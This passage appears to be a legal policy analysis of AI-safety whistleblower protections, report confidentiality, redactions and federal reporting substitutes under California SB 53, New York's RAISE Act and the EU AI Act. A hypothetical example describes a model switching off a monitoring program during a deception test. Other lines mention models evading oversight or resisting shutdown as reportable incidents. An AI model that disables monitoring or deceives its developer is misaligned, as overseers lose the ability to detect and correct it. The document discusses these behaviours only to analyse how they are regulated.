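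A company that operates in both the EU and California can reuse some of the work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample text for developers, draws on both the EU Code and SB 53. A company could write one framework, send the full version to the AI Office and publish a redacted version to meet California's requirements. It could also reuse its risk assessment, since the findings in a Model Report would supply most of what a transparency report has to summarise. Cal OES would still receive only the public version.

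## Reports from employees and the public

Companies write their own incident reports, internal-use summaries and Model Reports, so officials may never learn of a finding that a company leaves out. The company's employees are most likely to notice the omission. California gives some employees special protection if they report problems, New York relies on its general whistleblower law, and the EU has extended its existing whistleblower rules to the AI Act. Members of the public can report incidents to Cal OES, and businesses that build products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office.

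### Who is protected in California

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", whom the California Legislature defined as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives a broad and a narrow reading of this phrase. In the whistleblower provisions, a theft of model weights is a critical safety incident if it causes any loss of property, so everyone who works on information security might be covered. On the narrow reading, only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk would be. A court may eventually settle the question, but until then some employees will have to decide whether to report without knowing if they are covered.

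California's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The bill covered contractors until September 2025, when legislators removed them in a late change listed in a California State Assembly analysis. San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) compared the law with federal laws for the aviation, car and rail industries, which protect contractors as well as employees and let workers report any safety hazard.

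Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that companies feared for their trade secrets and feared that wider protection would let more people abuse it. This argument is weaker here than it would be against protecting leaks to the press, because SB 53 protects only reports made inside the company or to public authorities, and it exempts covered employees' reports from the public records law.

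The newspaper also wrote that the state's expert group had recommended protecting contractors, but the group was less definite. In a passage quoted by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which criticised the group's advice as too weak, the group called the coverage of contractors "a central question" and mentioned costs as well as benefits. The experts had left the question open, and legislators chose the narrower coverage.

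### What employees may report, and to whom

SB 53 protects covered employees who report that a catastrophic risk from the developer's activities creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or that the developer has violated the law's transparency and reporting rules. They must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they do not need proof.

The law protects covered employees who report danger from a catastrophic risk, which by definition need not have happened yet. Its text therefore does not support San Francisco Public Press's report that employees are mostly protected only after somebody has been hurt. Most kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but that term only helps to determine which employees are covered.

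The required size of the risk is a more serious obstacle. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show that a problem could cause enough damage. She overstated the standard of proof, but an employee needs some reason to think that the harm could pass the threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an employee who expected 49 deaths would not meet it.

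Reporting a violation is easier than reporting a danger, because the employee does not have to estimate the harm. Violations include failing to report a critical safety incident and, for a large developer, failing to follow its own published framework. California's general whistleblower law already allows any employee, whether or not SB 53 covers them, to report a suspected violation of law to a government agency, and SB 53 preserves that right. A product engineer outside the safety team is therefore protected when reporting that the company hid an incident, but not when reporting that a model is dangerous if the company has broken no law.

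Covered employees may take either kind of report to:

- the Attorney General, who runs a whistleblower hotline;
- a federal authority;
- a manager with authority over them;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, asked whether "the Attorney General" in SB 53 means California's or the federal one. It almost certainly means California's, since the law lists federal authorities separately and requires the same official to send state legislators a yearly report on what employees have disclosed. She also asked whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, which is harder to answer.

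Cal OES is not on the list, even though it receives the companies' own reports. An employee who suspects a violation can still report it to Cal OES under the general law, but an employee who only wants to warn of a danger is safer going to the Attorney General. That warning may not lead to any action, because, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when a company has broken no law. SB 53 does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

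### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for raising concerns anonymously. The company must update the person who raised a concern every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report, so a middle manager cannot easily suppress a complaint.

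The law leaves the design of the channel to the company. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the company's own lawyers, who owe it their loyalty, could run the channel, and that nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to work out who made a report. If only four people ran the test described in a report, the company could quickly identify the employee who made the report.

An employee may use the channel on a good-faith belief, but SB 53's ban on retaliation protects only employees who had reasonable cause for their belief. A sincere employee with little evidence could therefore use the channel properly, be identified and dismissed, and have no claim under the law.

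### Protection from retaliation

SB 53 forbids frontier developers of any size from punishing a covered employee for making a protected report, or from using a policy or contract that prevents such reports. Developers must also tell covered employees about these rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year.

If a company dismisses an engineer a month after she reports a violation and she sues, she must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. While the case continues, she can ask for a temporary order against the company. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would discourage other employees from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins,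 the court may make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

Luskin criticised SB 53 for not specifying back pay or damages, but the law leaves all other state remedies available, and the Institute for Law & AI expects that employees could recover damages. The Institute puts the fine for violating the whistleblower rules at up to $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. A lawsuit and the publicity would deter a company with $500 million in revenue more than the whistleblower fine would.

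### Reports from members of the public

Anyone can confidentially report a critical safety incident through Cal OES's online portal. The form for the public has the same four fields as the one for developers. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

This difference could matter when an outsider learns of an incident first. Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. The victim of a reportable attack could likewise know about it days before the developer does, but Cal OES would not have to review the victim's report.

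The weaker duty has practical reasons. A public form will attract complaints about rude chatbots and broken software, and Cal OES has no dedicated income to pay for sorting them. Outsiders will also struggle with the field that asks why an incident qualifies. A factory owner whose machines have been hacked can describe the damage, but is unlikely to know whether the attackers used stolen model weights or how much computing power went into training the model. Cal OES could at least check public reports for deaths and injuries, which are easy to recognise. Its yearly report covers only incidents it has reviewed, so it would omit any public reports left unread.

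### New York's general whistleblower law

When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, San Francisco Public Press reported that New York would rely on its existing whistleblower law to protect AI companies' employees. The Act has no equivalent of California's "covered employee" category or California's anonymous internal reporting channel.

In some ways, New York's employees are better protected. The general law, section 740 of the state's Labor Law, covers current and former employees and individual contractors, whatever their jobs. It protects reports of suspected violations of law and of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and sets no minimum number of victims.

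It also has the drawback that employees must normally make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor, and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem, before going to a public body. Exceptions include cases where the danger is imminent and serious, or where the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act. SB 53 has no such requirement, so an engineer in San Francisco can go straight to the Attorney General.

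### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The European Commission launched a whistleblower tool for the AI Act in November 2025. Insiders can use it to report suspected breaches directly to the AI Office in any official EU language. They can remain anonymous, even while receiving updates and answering officials' questions through the tool.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, former employees and job applicants, if they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. It can also protect relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI considers this important in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. The directive protects people who go public only in limited circumstances,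 such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

The Directive works through the national laws of EU countries. An engineer employed in Paris can rely on French law, but an engineer in San Francisco would find it hard to use the Directive against an American employer, even though the AI Office would receive both reports in the same way. The Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, and it does not limit this to staff in Europe. An employee could not easily sue under that passage, but the AI Office could ask a signatory about it.

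Article 89 of the AI Act gives "downstream providers", the businesses that build AI systems on another company's model, the right to complain to the AI Office about a breach of the Act. A complaint must give a contact point for the model's provider, describe the facts, identify the rules concerned and explain why the business thinks the provider broke them. For example, a company that sells medical software might complain that its supplier had withheld information about the model's limits. Before complaining, the company would have to consider its dependence on the supplier, which may set the prices it pays and control its access to new models.

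Ordinary users have no right to complain to the AI Office. Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, they can complain to a national market surveillance authority, which may pass the matter on to the Office.

### An example: a finding missing from the summary

In an extension of the earlier example, the developer whose in-house model switched off a monitoring program during a deception test in May 2027 also has an office in Paris. On 30 June it sends Cal OES and the DFS office a summary that calls the remaining risk acceptable and does not mention the test. The company still plans to release the model in September, and an engineer who helped run the test believes officials should know about it.

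In California, the engineer is very likely a covered employee, because deception of the developer is one of the four kinds of critical safety incident and her job is to assess how likely it is. It is less certain that the company broke the law. SB 53 sets no minimum content for a summary, so the omission alone may be lawful. But the law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an official reading the summary might well conclude that the model had never deceived anyone. The company could reply that it wrote the summary in good faith. The engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the law.

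| Place | Route | Condition for protection | What happens to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Manager, or covered colleague who can investigate | Reasonable cause to believe that the company violated SB 53, or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger | The company decides |
| California | Anonymous internal channel | Same | The engineer gets monthly updates; officers and directors see the report within a quarter |
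| California | Attorney General or a federal authority | Same | The Attorney General may investigate and sue; no federal agency has clear responsibility |
| California | Cal OES | Reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law | Cal OES may compare it with the summary but has no duty to review it |
| New York | Supervisor first, as a rule, then the DFS office or the Attorney General | Reasonable belief that the company broke the law, or that there is a substantial and specific danger to the public | The office can question the company; the whistleblower law sets no procedure for it |
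| European Union | AI Office's whistleblower tool | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of the AI Act | The AI Office can ask the company for records and reply to the engineer through the tool |

In California, the engineer's best option outside the company is the Attorney General, who can sue over a misleading summary. His staff would first need to see the summary, which the company sent to Cal OES. The engineer's report does not belong on the public incident form, because a model's deception in a test designed to elicit it is not a critical safety incident.

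In the EU, the company probably has no duty to tell the AI Office about the test until the September release, so the engineer might have no breach to report before then. After the release, she would have a much stronger case if the company had signed the Code and left the test out of its Model Report.

If the engineer were a contractor in California, neither SB 53 nor the general whistleblower law would protect her unless a court decided that she was really an employee. Leaving the company could also weaken her position, because SB 53 does not mention former employees, who may still have a lot to lose. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a US Senate hearing in 2024 that people at the company stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise it.

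The state's November 2026 report on AI safety recommended extending the protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025, would cover both groups nationwide. As Luskin describes it, the bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

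## Who may see a filed report

California and New York exempt companies' incident reports from their public records laws, so a journalist who asks Cal OES or New York's DFS office for one will almost certainly not get it. The European Union has no blanket exemption for documents the AI Office holds. The Office would have to consider each request under the EU's general law on access to documents, but court decisions about other confidential files suggest it would usually refuse.

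| Document | Officials who may read it | Can a journalist or researcher get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report, California | Cal OES staff | No right to it |
| Internal-use summary, California | Cal OES staff with a specific need to know | No right to it |
| Covered employee's report, California | Staff of the Attorney General or other authority that received it | No right to it |
| Incident report, New York | DFS office staff | No right to it |
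| Internal-use summary, New York | Staff whom the DFS office authorises | Almost certainly no right to it, despite a drafting error |
| Incident report or Model Report, EU | AI Office staff and others who help to apply the AI Act | May request it, but the AI Office would probably refuse |
| Text blacked out of a published document, California and New York | Nobody, unless an investigation obtains it | No |

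### California

The California Public Records Act lets anyone see the records of state and local agencies unless an exemption applies. SB 53 adds exemptions for incident reports, internal-use summaries and covered employees' reports. The incident report exemption covers reports from the public as well as from developers, because it applies to any critical safety incident report submitted through Cal OES's portal. A victim who reports an attack could still publish their own copy of the report.

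Normally, an agency must black out the confidential parts of a record and release the rest. SB 53 exempts the whole report, so Cal OES does not have to release even the date of an incident.

The exemption allows Cal OES to refuse a request for an incident report but does not forbid it to publish one, for example to warn other companies about a weakness. Other laws, such as those protecting trade secrets, might limit what it could release. If Cal OES showed an exempt report to a single journalist, it would generally lose the right to withhold that report from other members of the public.

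SB 53 gives internal-use summaries further protection. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" so that only staff with a specific need to know can read reports related to internal use, and to protect those reports from unauthorised access. The law does not specify who decides whether an official needs to know, or require Cal OES to record who has opened a file.

The need-to-know rule does not mention incident reports in general, but it probably covers those in which the developer has stated that the incident was associated with internal use, since these are also reports "related to internal use". A report of an incident involving a model that customers were using would fall outside the rule, and Cal OES could circulate it more widely among its staff.

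CalMatters (2025) reported that incident reports would go, possibly redacted, to the Legislature and Newsom instead of the public. SB 53 allows but does not require Cal OES to send them. Bauer-Kahan, whose Assembly committee examined the bill, therefore has no more right to read an incident report than a journalist does.

Journalists may have more success with records about the filings. SB 53's exemption covers the reports themselves, but not a log of how many have arrived, a company's letter choosing its filing schedule, or instructions to staff on handling reports. Cal OES could try to withhold these under the Public Records Act's exemption for records of complaints and investigations, or under its general clause, which protects records when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. Cal OES would find it hard to use the general clause to withhold a bare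 count of filings, which contains no information about any model. The count would help to answer Bauer-Kahan's question about whether anyone is complying with the law. But the Act covers only existing records, so Cal OES would not have to compile a count if it had never kept one.

### New York

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the 2026 amendment, exempts from the state's Freedom of Information Law (Article 6 of the Public Officers Law) both incident reports and reports of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It also exempts copies that the DFS office sends to other government bodies.

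The clause appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports made "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. In SB 53, one section contains both the duty to publish a framework and the duty to file internal-use summaries, so California's cross-reference is correct. New York seems to have copied the cross-reference but put the duty in a different section.

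A requester could argue that summaries filed under section 1422 are therefore not exempt. A court would probably reject this argument, because section 1421 does not require anyone to file a report of an internal-use assessment, so on that reading the exemption would protect nothing. The law also requires the DFS office to set up a way of submitting the summaries "confidentially". If the requester did win, the office could still rely on the general exemption for trade secrets and other commercial information whose release would seriously damage a company's competitive position. But it would then have to justify withholding the information in each summary, which it does not have to do under the special exemption.

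New York's rule on access inside the office is looser than California's. The office must take "all reasonable precautions" to limit internal-use reports to staff "authorized to know" what they contain. A manager could therefore authorise the whole office, whereas California limits access to officials who need the information. The difference will matter little while New York's office has only a few employees.

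The special exemption does not cover a developer's disclosure statement. The DFS office could still withhold some of the ownership information in it, for example to protect individual investors' privacy, but only under one of the Freedom of Information Law's general exemptions.

If the DFS office refused a journalist's request by saying that it was withholding two of a company's reports, the journalist would learn that the company had filed twice. The office might try to avoid this by neither confirming nor denying that it had any reports. In 2018, in *Abdur-Rashid v. New York City Police Department*, New York's highest court allowed the city's police to give that answer to two men who asked whether the police had kept them under surveillance. It is unclear whether the court's reasoning would extend to a regulator's files on a company.

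### Professional secrecy in the EU

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national market surveillance authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. It protects trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of inspections and investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. Article 55 applies these rules to information from providers of models with systemic risk. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union separately binds EU officials to professional secrecy, even after they leave their jobs.

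AI Office officials, national authorities that receive incident reports and outside experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate models may all read confidential material as part of their work, and all must keep it secret. Article 78 has no equivalent of California's need-to-know test. The authorities must also protect the information against cyberattacks, ask only for strictly necessary data, and delete it when they no longer need it. The deletion duty limits what historians could learn, because nobody can request a Model Report that the AI Office has deleted.

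Article 78 makes an exception for cases where EU law allows people to disclose trade secrets. Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects, among other things, disclosures made to exercise freedom of expression or to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. A newspaper that published a leaked Model Report could rely on Article 5 if the company sued it for revealing trade secrets, but the article would not give the newspaper a right to obtain the report from the AI Office.

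### How the AI Office would decide a request

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. Requesters don't have to give a reason. An American journalist in San Francisco has no such right, although the Commission may grant access anyway, and a colleague in Paris could make the request.

The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer a request, and can take another 15 in exceptional cases, such as when the document is very long. If it refuses, the journalist can ask it to reconsider, and then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to the EU's General Court. Before releasing a company's document, the Commission must consult the company unless it is clear whether the document should be released.

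The Commission must refuse access to a Model Report or an incident report if disclosure would undermine public security, however strong the public interest in the document. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an inspection, investigation or audit, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

The Commission must ordinarily examine each document and release the harmless parts. However, the Court of Justice lets it presume that releasing certain kinds of file would cause harm. The Court recognised this presumption for state aid investigations in *Commission v Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010). In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), an energy company wanted the file on a cartel so that it could claim damages from the members. The Court allowed the Commission to presume that disclosure would harm both its investigations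 and the members' commercial interests. In merger cases, the presumption applies even after the investigation has ended.

These cases were decided partly on the ground that competition law has its own rules on who may see the file, which would have little effect if anyone could get the file under Regulation 1049/2001. The AI Office could make a similar argument from Article 78, most convincingly for an incident report that had led to a formal investigation. The Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic are an example.

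A Model Report is a harder case because a signatory sends one for every new model, whether or not officials suspect a problem. The journalist could argue that receiving a routine document is not an investigation. But in *France v Schlyter* (2017), the Court defined an investigation broadly, as a structured and formal procedure in which the Commission collects and analyses information to take a position. The AI Office could plausibly argue that its review of Model Reports fits that definition.

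The journalist's best precedent is probably *PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* (2020). A drug company tried to stop the agency from releasing a clinical study report that the company had submitted to get a medicine approved. The Court ruled that the agency did not have to presume the report was confidential, and that the company had to show specifically how disclosure would harm it. A Model Report resembles a clinical study report, since both contain a company's evidence that its product is safe enough to sell. But the medicines agency wanted to publish, so the case shows that an authority may examine a report passage by passage and release most of it, but does not establish that the AI Office must.

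If the AI Office relied on the presumption, the journalist could try to show that it did not cover a particular document, or that an overriding public interest justified disclosure. A general appeal to transparency would not be enough. In *EnBW*, even a company's wish to claim damages did not count as such an interest unless the company could show that it needed the particular documents to do so. A researcher who had evidence that a model on sale was helping people to make pathogens would have a better argument than one who wanted to compare companies' safety tests. But the public security exception might then apply, and no public interest can override it.

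No EU court appears to have decided a case about AI Act documents yet. The AI Office would probably refuse requests for recent Model Reports and for incident reports under investigation. It could refuse only while a document's content justifies an exception under Regulation 1049/2001, normally for no more than 30 years, although commercial secrets can stay confidential for longer.

### What companies may remove from published documents

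California and New York both let a company redact a public framework or transparency report only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A company may not remove a passage just because it is embarrassing or might lead to a lawsuit. But the company decides first whether a redaction is necessary, and "trade secrets" can cover a lot of information about how it builds and tests a model.

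The published version must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. Suppose the company in the earlier example describes the May test, in which its model switched off a monitoring program, in its September 2027 transparency report. In a useful note, the company would explain that it had removed two paragraphs about how the model did this because attackers could copy the method. A note reading "details removed for security reasons" would be much less informative. The laws do not specify how detailed a note must be, so the company could argue that the vaguer note was sufficient.

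The business groups that opposed quarterly internal-use summaries also objected to the duty to justify redactions, in a joint letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They argued that it would be more effective not to require companies to disclose confidential information at all. SB 53 already lets a company give a vaguer description when a justification could itself reveal the secret. Their argument would be stronger if it didn't. If companies could redact without a note, as in the summaries published under the EU's Code of Practice, readers might not know that anything was missing.

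### Whether anyone checks the redactions

Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act requires a company to send the state the text it has redacted, and neither gives Cal OES or the DFS office an explicit right to ask for it. The company must keep the unredacted information for five years. An official who doubts a redaction can read the company's note about it, but cannot check the note against the original text unless the Attorney General obtains that text in an investigation or lawsuit.

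Earlier bills would have given officials more access. SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General request unredacted copies of a developer's records. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, would have required companies to send a redacted safety protocol to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. Either could then have requested a copy with redactions "only to the extent required by federal law". The 2026 amendment removed this right, but the final law requires companies to explain their redactions to the public, which the 2025 version did not.

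The 2025 version would also have required companies to keep the unredacted protocol, and test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The final law requires five years but does not specify when they begin. The natural starting point is publication, in which case the company in the example could delete the redacted paragraphs in September 2032. If it sold the model until the end of 2030, the 2025 version would have required it to keep the protocol and test records until the end of 2035.

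The DFS office may be able to restore some of this access by requiring companies to send it their frameworks, though the RAISE Act does not specify whether these would be redacted. To help officials check anything, the rule would need to require the full text, since they can already read the published version on the company's website.

California is also considering independent verification of companies' safety frameworks. Newsom's September order asked agencies to recommend how the state could require it, CalMatters reported. The state's recommendations, unveiled on 18 November, include ongoing oversight requirements for developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). Verifiers would probably need to read the unredacted frameworks to check whether companies follow the parts withheld from the public.

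The AI Office receives the full Model Report, so it can check whether a signatory's published summary omits a serious finding and ask the company why. The public might not hear about the exchange, because Article 78 also covers what officials learn from it.

### Is the secrecy broader than it needs to be?

Supporters of secrecy argue that it encourages companies to be frank and keeps dangerous details from attackers. Bommasani and colleagues made the first argument, citing confidential accident reporting in aviation. The California Constitution requires the Legislature to justify any law that limits public access to official records, and the Legislature cited security to justify the exemptions. The business groups also raised security when they warned that attackers might obtain the filings.

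Companies also have commercial reasons to limit disclosure. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reported that some safety organisations, including some funded by AI companies, warned that too much compulsory transparency could put leading developers at a competitive disadvantage. According to Gandhi of Encode AI, AI companies also cited harm to their public image when they lobbied on the whistleblower provisions.

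The argument that secrecy encourages frank reports is weaker for AI than for aviation, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to report, while NASA's system depends on volunteers. Secrecy might still encourage a company to write a fuller account than the short statement the law requires, though there is no public evidence yet that it does. The aviation example also supports hiding who made a report more than hiding what happened, since NASA removes the names from its reports and publishes many of the accounts in a searchable database.

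The security argument is strong for some passages. A description of how a model got past its monitoring could help an attacker, especially before other companies had fixed the same weakness. But the exemptions also cover the date of an incident and whether it involved internal use, which would rarely help an attacker. They have no expiry date, so they would still protect a description of a weakness that every company had fixed ten years earlier. They also hide reports that would only embarrass a company as completely as dangerous ones, although embarrassment is not a valid reason for redacting a public document.

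In its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also argued for openness. It repeated Bommasani and colleagues' comparison with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and presented the bill's transparency reports as a way to prevent such concealment. Yet the internal-use assessments, which legislators made confidential, contain the same kind of knowledge about the dangers of a company's own product. Under SB 53 a few officials can read a summary of these assessments, which is more than the tobacco companies' regulators could do, but independent scientists cannot.

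A blanket exemption spares officials from reviewing every report line by line, which would require technical experts to spot hazardous details. It also avoids possible lawsuits by companies trying to stop a release, and the risk that Cal OES publishes a dangerous passage by mistake and cannot take it back. Without the exemption, legislators could reduce these problems by requiring incident reports to be released after a fixed delay, such as two years. Many of the weaknesses they describe would be out of date by then, and the staff would have fewer urgent decisions to make. Legislators could also let companies propose redactions on the grounds that already apply to their public documents.

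## Federal substitutes and sharing between governments

Journalists have almost no way of getting the reports that companies file, but officials may share some of them with other governments. California and New York may also let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's. Cal OES has probably not approved one yet, because no existing federal standard comes close to qualifying. If it approved one, developers that chose the federal standard could stop reporting incidents to Cal OES.

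### How California's substitute would work

SB 53 sets out this arrangement, known as federal deference, in the section on incident reports. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, it works as follows:

1. Cal OES identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The document must also aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
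2. Cal OES may then adopt a regulation designating that document. It doesn't have to.
3. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to Cal OES.
4. The state treats the developer as complying with its incident-reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If the developer breaches the federal standard, it also breaches state law.
5. The developer can withdraw its declaration. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

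The fourth step could make a voluntary standard binding. If a federal agency published guidance asking developers to report incidents within ten days, a developer could normally ignore it without penalty. But a developer that had told Cal OES it would follow the guidance would violate SB 53 by reporting on the eleventh day. It could return to the state's rules at any time, since the law sets no notice period for withdrawing, but withdrawing would probably not undo an earlier violation.

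SB 53's deference to federal rules applies only to incident reports. The duty to send internal-use summaries is in another section of the law, so a developer that used the federal route would still have to send them to Cal OES.

California agencies must normally publish a proposed regulation and accept comments for at least 45 days, so the public could object to a designation. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to publish the names of developers that then choose to follow the federal standard. If the federal government later weakened the standard, those developers could follow the weaker version until Cal OES revoked the designation.

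### New York's version

New York copied most of this, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls the result "federal reciprocity". The main difference in the New York State Senate's text is that a developer using the federal route must send the DFS office copies of its incident reports at the same time as it sends them to federal authorities.

The two states could also reach different decisions on the same federal standard, because each compares it with its own deadline. A federal rule that gave developers seven days to report would be stricter than California's 15 days but looser than New York's 72 hours. Cal OES could designate it as a substitute, but the DFS office probably could not, so a developer might meet California's requirement by reporting to the federal government and still have to file directly in New York.

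### What California could lose

Under SB 53, a federal standard can qualify without requiring any report to California. Suppose California and New York designate the same federal standard, five large developers adopt it, and each has one reportable incident in a year. The federal agency would receive five reports and the DFS office five copies, but Cal OES would receive nothing unless federal officials chose to share the reports. Without them, its yearly publication would omit all five incidents, and readers might conclude that the year had been safe.

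A single federal report spares a company from filling in several forms in the first days of an emergency, and federal agencies have classified information and technical staff that Cal OES lacks. New York's rule keeps nearly all of these benefits, because sending a copy takes minutes.

Cal OES could protect its access to reports without new legislation. It can refuse to designate any federal standard, so it could wait for one that requires copies of reports to go to the states. It is less clear whether Cal OES could designate a standard without that requirement and add the requirement itself, because SB 53 gives it no explicit power to attach conditions.

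### Does any federal standard qualify?

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a federal reporting bill in June 2026. His announcement in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* stated that the United States had no clear and formal way to learn when something went wrong with an advanced model. Keith (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI legislation.

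The federal government's existing arrangements with developers mostly concern unreleased models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes voluntary agreements under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

President Trump added to these arrangements with an executive order on 2 June 2026. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to contact the government before releasing a model. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity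 and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gave the deadline for the framework as 1 August. Neither firm describes any duty to report incidents.

**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control:

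- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the others.

The accord could not replace California's incident reports. As these accounts describe it, it sets no standard for reporting incidents to a government, so Cal OES would have nothing to compare with SB 53. Under the accord, a company whose agents broke into another firm's servers would tell its own directors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and does not establish a common government-appointed auditor. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but SB 53 lets Cal OES designate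 only federal documents, and a reporting standard written by companies would not be one.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will eventually become laws or regulations. If Congress enacted them, it would have to add a duty to report to the government before the law could qualify.

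**Bills in Congress.** Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering dangerous activity and to send more information as it became available. Reportable events would include theft of model weights and attempts by a model to evade oversight or resist shutdown. The bill would probably meet California's requirements on reporting speed and most types of incident. But it would cover only models the department had designated as capable enough to pose significant risks, so a model trained with more than 10^26 operations could fall outside it.

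A separate bill would create a voluntary programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology for reporting AI flaws, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. Being voluntary would not automatically disqualify the programme as a federal substitute, since SB 53 accepts guidance documents, but its standards on what to report and when would have to be as strict as the state's.

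The closest federal match is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The bill would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Large developers would also send summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

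Parts of the bill go further than the state laws:

- The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists weight theft and loss of control as reportable incidents without mentioning any need for injury. If the bill's full definition matches the summary, the theft of a model would be reportable even if nobody was hurt.
- A developer that redacted a public document would have to send the Under Secretary the full text, which neither state requires.
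- The internal-use summaries would be due from companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. An AI start-up with $100 million in revenue, which is exempt in both states, could therefore have to file them.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive both incident reports and internal-use summaries. California's Attorney General could then read filings that now go to Cal OES, and SB 53 would arguably let him pass the incident reports to Cal OES. But the July version of the bill would also override the state reporting laws, so California would no longer need its deference clause.

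### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress has not yet overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

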